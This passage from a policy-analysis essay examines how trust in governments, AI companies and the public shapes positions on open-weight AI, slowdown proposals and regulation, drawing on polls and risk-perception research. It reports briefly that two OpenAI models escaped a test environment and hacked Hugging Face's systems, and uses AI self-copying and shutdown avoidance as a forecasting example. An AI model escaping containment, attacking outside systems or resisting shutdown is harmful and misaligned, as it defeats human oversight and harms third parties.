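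- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, which can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones
- requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed

Amodei's position is consistent, even though in the simple picture someone whose greatest fear is concentrated power should want wide access. He thinks whether a dictatorship's models have open weights is irrelevant to his main fear, so in the break-even model he in effect sets r, the share of the abuse risk that remains under wide access, close to 1 for authoritarian states. His distrust of these states is a reason to keep them from getting the strongest AI, which is the purpose of chip controls, rather than a reason to favor open weights.

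He also trusts the same government with some tasks but not others. He would let American officials block his own company's models under a suitable law, but not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. He even thinks China might cooperate on tests for biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too. That resembles Hardin's kind of trust, which requires no belief in the other side's goodwill.

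Critics doubted that the difference between Amodei's proposals and a ban would be large. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, rejects the idea that distillation is theft and compares it to how existing models learned from copyrighted books. Mandatory testing could also burden open models more than closed ones, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters or monitoring if the model fails a test. Amodei answers that tests should determine how large the difference is, and points to new training methods that might make open models safer.

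Part of Amodei's disagreement with the letter's signatories is about technology and would remain even if everyone trusted the same people. The signatories expect broad access to help defenders, while he thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology.

### A plan for slowing down

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the first 1,134 signatories. The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and see a real risk that its abilities will then outrun anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down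 now.

Views on alignment matter much more here than in the argument over the Pentagon's contract. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. People who expect developers to prevent such escapes with ease have less reason to want a way of slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day of the statement that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

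But trust also affects what people want to do about the danger. The signatories say that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies could just stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Bessent's argument that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Two people who equally fear losing control over AI could therefore disagree about a slowdown because only one expects China to keep an agreement.

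OpenAI endorsed the statement within days of signing the open-weights letter. The two are compatible, since the letter is about who may use models and the statement is about how fast companies should build new ones. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Ball explains that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because having no plan for one would be negligent.

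On August 4 the administration showed companies the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. It applies only to closed models, although Mitchell reports that officials were considering adding open ones. This is a strange choice for someone worried about misuse, because open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. There may also be a practical reason, because a voluntary system depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which is of little use to Chinese developers. But that would not explain leaving out American open models.

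The administration has kept the framework secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who has access to a model during the review. These logs could make it harder for a few insiders to misuse a model that nobody else has, but the public cannot check whether anyone keeps or reads them.

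### Whom each party trusts

The table summarizes each party's position, as inferred from its public statements and actions. The parties mostly appeal to competence, constraints or another party's incentives, and few rely on anyone's good intentions.

| Party | Trusts | Distrusts | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Itself, to choose among all lawful military uses | Anthropic, to keep supplying models without new limits | Constraints: it accepts limits set by law, but not by a supplier |
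| Commerce Department, in June | Approved American partners, to use Mythos 5 for defense | Anthropic, to keep dangerous abilities from foreign users | Competence: it doubted that the safeguards would hold |
| Amodei | The American government, to test models and block unsafe ones | The same government with mass domestic surveillance, and authoritarian states with frontier AI | Constraints: he wants a clear law and technical evidence |
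| Signatories of the open-weights letter | Many developers and researchers, to find flaws and build defenses | A few closed providers, to keep critical technology safe and available | Competence and constraints: many people can inspect open models, and competition limits each provider |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | The American government, to help organize a possible slowdown | Any company or country, to slow down alone | Interests: whoever slows down alone falls behind |
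| Sacks | American companies, to release models without waiting for permission | Officials who restrict access, and Anthropic when it cites safety | Interests: he expects competition to keep America ahead, and thinks Anthropic is protecting its business |

Some critics would trust almost none of these parties. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two letters point toward the same future, in which open models spread AI through the economy and public life while the few frontier companies help define the dangers and write the rules meant to restrain them.

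## People who agree about alignment and disagree about access

The parties to the disputes of 2026 disagreed about the law and the technology and had different commercial interests, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement came from trust. Comparing people with similar views on alignment helps, because if they still disagree about access, the difficulty of alignment is probably not the reason. To see what alignment views do explain, it helps to compare people who distrust the same institutions but disagree about how dangerous AI itself is.

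### Wiblin and Buterin

In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Vitalik Buterin how likely he thought AI was to cause a terrible outcome such as human extinction. Buterin had lowered his estimate from around 10 percent the year before to 8 or 9 percent, partly because AI seemed to have improved more slowly than many people expected. Wiblin's estimate was around 10 percent, perhaps slightly higher.

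Wiblin and Buterin still leaned in different directions on central control. Wiblin said he was somewhat more sympathetic to people who find it worrying but think it might be the lesser of two evils, although he could be persuaded otherwise. Buterin found the prospect of a totalitarian world government deeply scary, and thought it naive to deal with dangerous AI by giving one organization all the power.

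Wiblin suspected that this difference explained many arguments about AI that appear to be about technical questions, such as whether a model might deceive its developers about its aims. Someone who sees central authority as the greatest danger will dislike any argument that seems to justify more of it, while someone who broadly trusts authority can accept that rogue AI is a huge problem without feeling conflicted. Wiblin traced his own trust to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, where the people in charge made mistakes but he could generally count on them not to exploit him; Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia".

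The pair mostly fits the thesis. Wiblin feared misalignment most, followed closely by totalitarianism, dangerous centralization and misuse. He never said he feared misuse more than concentrated power. The interview is therefore evidence that trust affects how much central control people will tolerate, but weaker evidence that trust determines which human danger they fear most.

Buterin, whose d/acc program favors defensive technology over unlimited diffusion, suggested a compromise in which regulation would explicitly exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. He reasoned that the main benefits of open models, such as keeping data private and knowing that the model will not change or disappear, exist only for models that people can run themselves. Governments could then regulate the largest models without removing those benefits. He expected this to win over some opponents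 of regulation but not the companies building the largest models.

A shared figure of 10 percent can also hide a disagreement about alignment. Suppose one person puts the risk at 5 percent if a single project builds the most advanced AI and 15 percent if many do, while another person believes the reverse. If both consider the two futures equally likely, both will report 10 percent, yet they will want opposite policies for reasons unrelated to trust. Wiblin and Buterin did not give separate figures for the two futures. But Buterin did set out the usual case for centralized AI, which is that a single project has nobody to race and that someone could shut the AI down if necessary. He did not dispute these advantages, so his reluctance probably came from what a central authority might do with its power.

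He also pointed out that people who trust "the government" may be thinking only of their own. Many might accept some risk that their own government would become a world dictator, but they would feel differently if the dictator were chosen at random from the major governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Even if the American government were chosen, it would have been hard to predict who would lead it, because prediction markets at the time gave Donald Trump about a 52 percent chance of becoming president and Joe Biden about 35 percent.

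By late 2026 Buterin was arguing against a more specific form of central control in an essay answering Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes this as "Plan C", under which companies that care about safety would try to get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. The plan appeals only to people who think, as Buterin does, that unrestrained development is dangerous, but they also have to agree on which companies to trust. Buterin warned that the plan could create mistrust even among safety-focused companies, each of which might see another as the rival to beat. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he thought safety should not depend on one laboratory with a decisive lead and wanted broader institutional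 checks.

### Khosla and Andreessen

Two people who don't worry much about misalignment can also disagree about access. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI, defended the company against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Another investor, Marc Andreessen, accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

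Khosla and Andreessen had similar views of the danger from AI itself, judging by the posts quoted in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). Khosla opposed slowing AI down because he considered the danger from enemy states "orders of magnitude" bigger. Andreessen dismissed fears about AI as the kind of moral panic that greets every important new technology. Neither gave a probability, and Khosla's comparison leaves room for some concern, but neither thought misalignment was a reason to hold AI back.

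Khosla and Andreessen distrusted different people. Khosla wanted to keep the strongest AI from China, which he believed was already fighting an economic war with the United States. Andreessen supported open-source AI to keep a few big companies and government agencies from controlling the technology. When Khosla wondered who would decide how AI gets aligned, Andreessen suggested it might be "crazed activist lunatics" at a handful of West Coast technology companies.

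Andreessen also doubted that restrictions would work. If AI were like the bomb, he argued, OpenAI would need armed guards, security clearances and constant surveillance inside the company. He thought Chinese spies could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug in USB sticks, and he assumed that China was downloading American AI research every night. If he was right, restricted access would keep the technology from nearly everyone except the adversary Khosla feared. Khosla agreed that the leading companies needed better security and wanted the government to help provide it. They still disagreed about access, presumably because Khosla thought the security problem could be fixed.

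Andreessen worked through the comparison between AI and the bomb and called it absurd because AI is mathematics and not a nuclear weapon. Howard and O'Keefe disagreed about much the same thing, and it is not mainly a matter of trust. If Andreessen came to believe that one model could decide a war, he might want guards around it even if he disliked their employer. So the exchange is good evidence that alignment views do not explain every dispute over access, but only moderate evidence that trust does.

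Financial interest is another possible explanation, at least for Khosla. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, a commentary from the business school IESE, points out that people on his side assume only certain people and companies can be trusted with the technology. The commentary calls it odd that he did not propose nationalizing AI development, since the government ran the actual Manhattan Project. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, so leaving the technology with private companies suited him, though he may sincerely have thought they would do a better job than the government would.

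Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the exchange to complain that some people lobbying to limit open-source AI cited military and economic security, while others cited existential risk, which he called a fantasy. Evidently, both people who fear extinction and people who hardly think about it support restricting access, so we can infer little about someone's views on alignment from their support for it.

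### Buterin and Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic, is better known online as Beff Jezos. He is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Fortune (2023) reported that e/acc supporters especially like to criticize people who want to slow AI down for humanity's safety. In March 2026 Verdon debated Buterin on a podcast from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Both men distrust concentrated power, but they disagree about the danger from AI itself. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto, 2026) describes Buterin's side as wanting to accelerate carefully for fear of losing control, and Verdon's as believing that progress is the only way forward.

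If trust alone determined people's views on policy, Buterin and Verdon would agree. They do seem fairly close on access. Buterin wants open tools that people can run themselves, and Verdon's interview in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) was about decentralization and a possible "Second Amendment for AI", a phrase that compares a right to have AI with the right to own guns.

Buterin and Verdon disagree much more about speed. Coinlive reported that Buterin said in the debate he would feel safer if human-level AI arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers get ahead, and that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can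 concentrate it.

Khosla and Andreessen had the opposite disagreement. Both wanted AI to advance quickly, but they disagreed about who should have it. The two pairs suggest that alignment views mainly affect how fast people want AI to develop, while trust mainly affects whom they want to have it. Four people are too few to establish this, especially when they are known for arguing in public. Buterin also had other reasons for preferring a slower pace. He was troubled that some people were building advanced technology while others in the same city were homeless.

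Trust also affects views about speed, because someone has to enforce a slowdown. But distrust does not clearly favor going faster. In 2024 Wiblin remarked that the first developer of vastly superhuman AI would probably be a major company or a government, which might not share it. That gives anyone deeply suspicious of authority a reason to be nervous about getting there sooner. Verdon's position depends on competition continuing to spread power even at the frontier, where few organizations can afford the chips. He and Buterin can distrust the same people and still disagree about whether speed would help those people or their rivals.

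The reception of an earlier essay, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), suggests that some disagreements about AI risk are about how to respond to it. The essay appeared a month after Andreessen published a manifesto for technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's optimism but argued that AI was fundamentally different from other technologies and called for special caution, which accelerationists usually resist. Yet Andreessen shared the essay approvingly, and so did an account known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin and Buterin both thought it had succeeded because it took the fear of totalitarianism seriously. If they were right, many accelerationists objected less to the claim that AI is dangerous than to the central control usually proposed in response. Wiblin also raised a more cynical explanation, that the essay pleased everyone because it avoided choosing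 a side. Sharing it also committed people to much less than accepting a law would have.

### How much trust matters if alignment succeeds or fails

Buterin told Wiblin that if people managed to stop AI from killing everyone, they might get a totalitarian government instead. Terrorists and dictators would both benefit from AI that reliably obeys them, so success at alignment makes it matter more who directs the AI and what limits they face. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another than about AI itself. His optimism about AI itself is compatible with fearing either terrorists or governments more.

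In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures that showed German soldiers from 1943 as ethnically diverse. Buterin thought the episode had probably turned many people against the whole concept of alignment, because they took it to mean a company imposing its politics on its users. Better methods of making models obey their developers would do little to reassure these people.

Let *a* be the chance that advanced AI does what people intend, and *h* the chance that, if it does, someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by seizing power. Things go well only if alignment succeeds and nobody causes such a catastrophe. The probability of both is *a*(1 − *h*).

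A woman who distrusts gatekeepers might put *h* at 15 percent under wide access and 25 percent under restricted access. The table shows how her estimate of the chance of a good outcome depends on her views about alignment. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Good outcome under wide access | Good outcome under restricted access | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% under both policies | 76.5% | 67.5% | Wide access |
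| 90% under wide access, 95% under restricted | 76.5% | 71.3% | Wide access |
| 10% under both policies | 8.5% | 7.5% | Wide access |
| 10% under wide access, 15% under restricted | 8.5% | 11.3% | Restricted access |

If access does not affect alignment, her preference stays the same, as in the break-even model. But the wrong policy is 9 percentage points worse for her if alignment will probably succeed and only 1 point worse if it will probably fail, because it matters less who has AI when few people can use it safely.

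Her distrust is also easier to outweigh when she is pessimistic about alignment. Restricted access is better only if it multiplies the chance of alignment by more than 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13. If that chance is 10 percent under wide access, raising it to 11.4 percent is enough, so a small discovery about alignment could make restricted access the better policy. If the chance is 90 percent, even raising it to 100 percent would not be enough, so no discovery about alignment could do the same for an optimist with her degree of distrust.

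The same applies in reverse to someone who trusts gatekeepers and puts *h* at only 5 percent under restricted access. Suppose he gives alignment a 10 percent chance under that policy. He should switch to wide access if it would raise that chance above about 11.2 percent.

Pessimists have a third option, which is to stop anyone from building such AI, but then they have to decide whether to trust whoever enforces the ban. Suppose an international body could reliably prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI but might become an equally bad tyranny. Leaving aside AI's other possible effects, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent should accept the body unless they think it is more than 90 percent likely to become a tyranny, and very few people distrust any institution that much. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 should reject the body if they think tyranny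 is more likely than that, as most people probably would.

Reasonable people who put the risk at 10 percent could easily fall on either side of whether to accept a powerful central authority. Wiblin called his and Buterin's estimates almost the most inconvenient possible, because people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 or at 1 in 2 can decide what to do much more easily. Trust may therefore have divided the two men partly because their estimates were in the range where it makes the most difference to that decision. Buterin also worried that such an authority might go on to forbid other technologies, such as genetic engineering to make people more intelligent.

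Any view about the technical difficulty of alignment is compatible with any opinion of governments, companies or the public. But a forecast of whether alignment will fail depends partly on trust, because it includes a judgment about whether developers will be careful. Franzen reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two people could agree about the technical problem, yet one could put the risk at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent because only the first expects developers to take enough time over it.

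Matching people on their overall estimates, as with Wiblin and Buterin, therefore also removes some of the differences in trust, and may make trust look less important than it is. A better comparison would match people on how likely they think alignment is to fail if a competent and honest developer has as much time as it needs.

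## Whether distrust causes the fear or follows from it

People who agree about alignment and disagree about access often trust different people, but that does not show that the trust came first. A woman may fear concentrated power because she distrusts her government. Or she may dislike AI because it threatens her job, and so distrust everyone connected with it, including the officials who regulate it. She may also have picked up both the distrust and the fear from her friends. Her distrust explains her fear only if coming to trust the government would make her less afraid.

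### Little trust and a strong wish for rules

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. Of those surveyed, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, so at least 26 percent had little or no confidence in either.

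Whether people distrust governments or AI developers more depends on the question. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, 20 percent in large technology companies and 9 percent in Congress. But Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that people trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, though more people distrusted AI companies than trusted them. Respondents gave positive ratings only to themselves, their families and their friends.

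Most Americans want rules for AI, even though they have little confidence in the government. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. If that 80 percent and Pew's 67 percent both held at the same time, at least 47 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules that they doubted it could enforce well.

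Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts share the public's worry that regulation will fall short. According to BABL AI's *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence’s Future, Pew Study Finds*, about six in ten in each group feared too little regulation more than too much, although 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well.

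A change of government offers a rough test of whether trust affects the demand for regulation. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. The table compares the change in trust with two measures of that demand. One comes from eWeek's account of Pew's comparison of the public and experts, and the other from a more recent Annenberg survey, described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

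| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The same, 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| The same, 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Worried about too little regulation (Pew) | 55% | 64% |
| The government has done too little (Annenberg) | 53% | 77% |

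Democrats and Republicans switched places on trust in the government but not on AI regulation. Democrats were more likely to want regulation when a Democrat was president, and they still are now that a Republican is. The gap between the parties seems to have grown, although Pew and Annenberg asked different questions. If people wanted AI regulation because they trusted the government, Democrats' support for it should have fallen.

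However, some Democrats may have lost confidence in the government because they think it regulates too little. People can doubt a regulator because they think it is lazy, is influenced by companies or might persecute its critics. Only the last doubt is a clear reason to fear giving the regulator more power, and Pew's question about effective regulation doesn't distinguish it from the others. These questions also provide little evidence about trust in the public, since a respondent who trusts her family and friends with AI might not trust ten million strangers with a model that can help design a virus.

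### Wanting control by officials one distrusts

Economists noticed the same combination of distrust and demand for regulation long before the current arguments about AI. *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), asked why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In their model, some people grow up civic, meaning that they avoid harming others, and some do not. When an uncivic person starts a business, the damage to everyone else, perhaps from pollution or dangerous products, is greater than the business's earnings. Voters can require entrepreneurs to get permission from an official. But officials come from the same population, so a society with many uncivic entrepreneurs also has many officials who demand bribes. Voters there still choose regulation because they prefer corrupt officials to having no control over businesses.

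Aghion and colleagues tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. Across the countries they studied, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business legally. They did not find this correlation when they looked only at poor countries.

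Their comparison of individuals is more useful for the question about AI because it separates distrust of different groups. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale, where a higher score meant the government, rather than individuals, should take more responsibility for providing for people. Each estimate uses more than 60,000 respondents and controls for country, age, gender, education and income. People who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher than people who did not. Those with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher. For those with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.10.

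These differences are small, but the third is a problem for a simple version of the thesis, that people oppose control because they distrust the officials in charge of it. If that were so, respondents with no confidence in civil servants should have scored clearly lower. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were actually 3 points more likely to think a planned economy could be preferable to a market one, and those who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely.

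The results better fit a comparative version of the thesis, in which people ask who would be worse. Someone can think officials are corrupt and still want them to supervise companies that she considers more dangerous. The break-even condition for restricted access, (1 − s)Np > (1 − r)kq, also depends on a comparison. Here p is the chance that a user causes a catastrophe, and q is the chance that a gatekeeper does. If a person comes to think worse of everyone and doubles her estimates of both, both sides of the inequality double and the better policy stays the same. Her distrust can reverse the result only if it changes p relative to q.

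Answers to a survey question about whether most people can be trusted may therefore be a poor guide to someone's view of access to AI. They did predict support for government control in the World Values Survey, but the dangers there were more ordinary. Corrupt officials who issue business permits take bribes, which voters may reasonably accept to keep out some bad businesses. A corrupt official who controls the strongest AI might make himself impossible to remove, and people who tolerate bribery have not shown that they would accept that risk.

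Aghion and colleagues also argue that regulation affects trust. After communism fell, governments gave up much of their control over societies where people already had little trust in one another. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people in these countries who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more than in the other countries surveyed, all OECD members. Distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more. They consider their evidence that distrust leads to regulation consistent with causation but not proof of it. If causation runs both ways, today's rules on access to AI could help create the trust or distrust that people later cite to defend them.

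### Trust as a cause and trust as a symptom

Psychologists have studied the same problem with nuclear power, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) food. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) reviewed this research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group asked. Most of the studies were surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and Siegrist wanted more experiments.

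Differences in knowledge are one likely reason for the variation. Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in *Perception of Hazards* (2000) that trust in the authorities was more closely related to perceived risk when people knew little about a hazard. Someone who cannot judge whether a model would help a terrorist has to rely on people who claim they can. If so, trust should matter more to the public's opinions than to those of AI researchers. But technical knowledge helps much more with estimating what a model can do than with predicting whether a future president will abuse it, so experts may rely on trust as much as anyone else when they make that prediction.

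In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) tested the direction of causation with three sets of data on British opinions of GM food. In the causal chain account, people who trust the regulators conclude that the food is safe and therefore accept it. In the associationist account, people first form a general opinion of GM food, which shapes both how risky they think it is and how far they trust its regulators. Only the associationist account predicts that the link between trust and perceived risk will mostly disappear among people who accept GM food to the same degree, because it holds that their general opinion produces both. The data fit the associationist account better.

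This is a strong reason to interpret polls about AI cautiously. A man who hates the technology may say that he distrusts the companies, the government and the users, and all three answers may express the same dislike. But a general dislike of AI is a poor explanation of the split between the two fears, because it should make misuse and concentrated power seem equally alarming to him. The associationist account would need a more specific feeling, such as affection for open-source software. A programmer who has spent twenty years in that community might think well of people who share code and badly of companies that don't, and both feelings might influence his estimate of what terrorists could do with open weights.

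The change of government is also useful evidence, because it changed whom people trusted for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Pew Research Center (2025) reported in November that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the share of Democrats had risen from 46 to 51 percent. Republicans had gained trust in the government and Democrats had lost it, so both changes are in the direction we would expect if distrust causes the fear.

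This evidence is weak, however. Democrats' concern had already risen from 31 to 46 percent between 2021 and 2023, under a president of their own party. By late 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned, although they differed greatly in trust. According to Mahoning Matters (2025), 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Republicans may also have followed Trump's enthusiasm for AI without thinking about who would regulate it. And the question was about concern in general, which could include concern about jobs or schoolwork.

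If distrust does cause the fear, bad news should affect the fear more than good news does. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) discusses Paul Slovic's 1993 finding that negative events at nuclear plants affected people's trust much more than positive ones did. One proven case of a government using a restricted model against its opponents could undo the effect of years of good behavior. It should also move people toward supporting wide access even if they have heard no new argument about alignment or terrorism.

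### Commercial interest

Companies might prefer whichever policy makes them more money and talk about trust only because it sounds better. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a Mozilla report estimating that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the money. If so, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work, and their developers have a lot to lose if customers switch. Krikorian remarks that the loudest safety arguments appeared around the time models became cheap enough to threaten this income, though he doesn't think anyone has to be acting in bad faith. The timing proves little, because models were also becoming more dangerous. Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favor of open weights, also has its own stake in open software.

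If money drives these positions, a company should favor open weights more when it falls behind and less when it takes the lead, even if the same people run the company and the country throughout. The trust explanation does not predict that shift, but it does predict that the company's leaders will change their minds when someone they distrust takes over the government, even if their business stays the same. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter even though they sell leading closed models, which fits the commercial explanation poorly, but signing did not oblige them to give anything away.

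Financial interest explains the public's opinions less well, since most people have no stake in an AI company. Among employees, its effect is hard to separate from that of trust. People who trust a developer are more likely to work there, and may then receive shares that give them a reason to defend it. Surveying researchers before and after they change jobs could help separate the two. If those who join a closed developer already supported restricted access, their new salaries did not cause that opinion.

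### Political worldview

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the kind of society they prefer. In later versions of this cultural theory of risk, people who value hierarchy worry most about those who disrupt social order, egalitarians about harm from powerful institutions, and individualists about restrictions on markets and personal freedom. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people who value hierarchy would fear misuse by the public, egalitarians would fear AI companies, and individualists would fear a government licensing board.

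Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and several colleagues tested the theory in experiments. In a study published in 2009, they asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which few people knew much about. Without further information, people with different worldviews had similar opinions. After reading the same balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits, they disagreed sharply.

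Another of these experiments, *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), is more directly about trust. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed people a fictional scientist with excellent credentials, and randomly varied which side he took on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. People were much more likely to consider him a trustworthy expert if his conclusion suited their worldview. Because his conclusion was random, this is good evidence that agreement can cause trust. But the experiment tested trust in what an expert knows, which is different from trust that a minister will not spy on the opposition.

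If the worldview explanation is right, people's fears about AI should match their opinions on unrelated subjects such as guns and pollution, and giving both sides the same information may drive them further apart. Replacing a corrupt official with an honest one should make little difference, because people would object to the office itself. If the fears depend instead on trust in particular gatekeepers, the replacement should make a large difference, and there is no reason to expect the fears to match opinions about guns.

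American opinion partly fits both explanations. Worldviews are meant to be fairly stable, so they cannot easily explain why the parties switched positions on trusting the government within two years. Whether a person's own party holds the White House explains that better. But worldview might explain why Democrats continued to want more regulation than Republicans did. It might also explain the parties' opinions of the European Union, which neither of them runs. Mahoning Matters reports that 54 percent of Democrats had a positive view of the EU's ability to regulate AI, while 52 percent of Republicans had a negative one. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

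### Beliefs about attack and defense

Someone may support restricted access because she expects attackers to beat defenders, regardless of how much she trusts whoever controls access. Her opinion should then depend on what the model can do. Like Amodei, she might worry much more about a model that can help design viruses than about one that finds software flaws, even if the same company controlled access to both and the same public used them. Trust does not obviously explain this difference.

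People should also change their minds when they learn something about the technology. The forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices did so to some extent. They became less worried about an outbreak after learning that AI had helped the novices less than expected, even though the trial gave them no new information about how many people want to start an epidemic.

Distrust may still produce a person's beliefs about attack and defense. Wiblin suspected that people who fear central authority resist any technical argument that seems to justify more of it. One way to check is to ask opponents of restricted access about a case where access isn't at issue. Someone who says that air filters and fast vaccines would stop an engineered virus should be just as optimistic about a natural virus that spreads in the same way. If they are pessimistic about the natural one,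 their optimism about defense probably comes from their politics.

### Beliefs about where AI will put power

Other people expect AI to concentrate power whichever policy a country adopts, because the strongest models need so much computing power. Distrust therefore gives them hardly any reason to support open weights. Amodei's distrust of authoritarian states is one example.

The relationship between trust and views on access should depend on this belief. Among people who think open models would let citizens resist a government, those who distrust the government should be much more likely to favor wide access. Among people who think the side with more computers will win anyway, trusting and distrustful people should favor wide access about equally often. A survey that ignored this belief would combine the two groups and might find only a weak relationship, even if it was very strong in the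 first group.

It can also change what distrustful people ask for. Krikorian supports open weights but thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which controls what the model can reach, remember and do. He compares users of closed AI products to farmers who bought tractors and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. Someone who shared his distrust of the large developers and accepted this argument would want open software and a way to take her stored data to a competitor, as well as downloadable weights.

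Two of these explanations depend on beliefs that researchers could vary in a single experiment. Each participant would read about a plan to restrict one AI model. The plan would randomly vary in who is in charge (the participant's own party or the other party), what the model is good at (biology or finding software flaws), and where it can run (on a laptop or only in a large data center). Trust should produce a difference in responses between the two parties, and beliefs about attack and defense should produce a difference between the two abilities. If beliefs about computing power matter, the party in charge should make more difference when the model runs on a laptop. Researchers can't assign worldviews or shareholdings at random, but they could ask participants about both.

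### How to measure a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute used another method to study disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Several participants attributed their changes to events outside the project.

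Rosenberg and colleagues measured a crux by its value of information, which is the average change its answer would make to someone's forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28 percent if it did. To be consistent, she has to lower it to about 15.7 percent if it doesn't, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. A startling event that she considers almost impossible would have a lower value because she doesn't expect it to happen.

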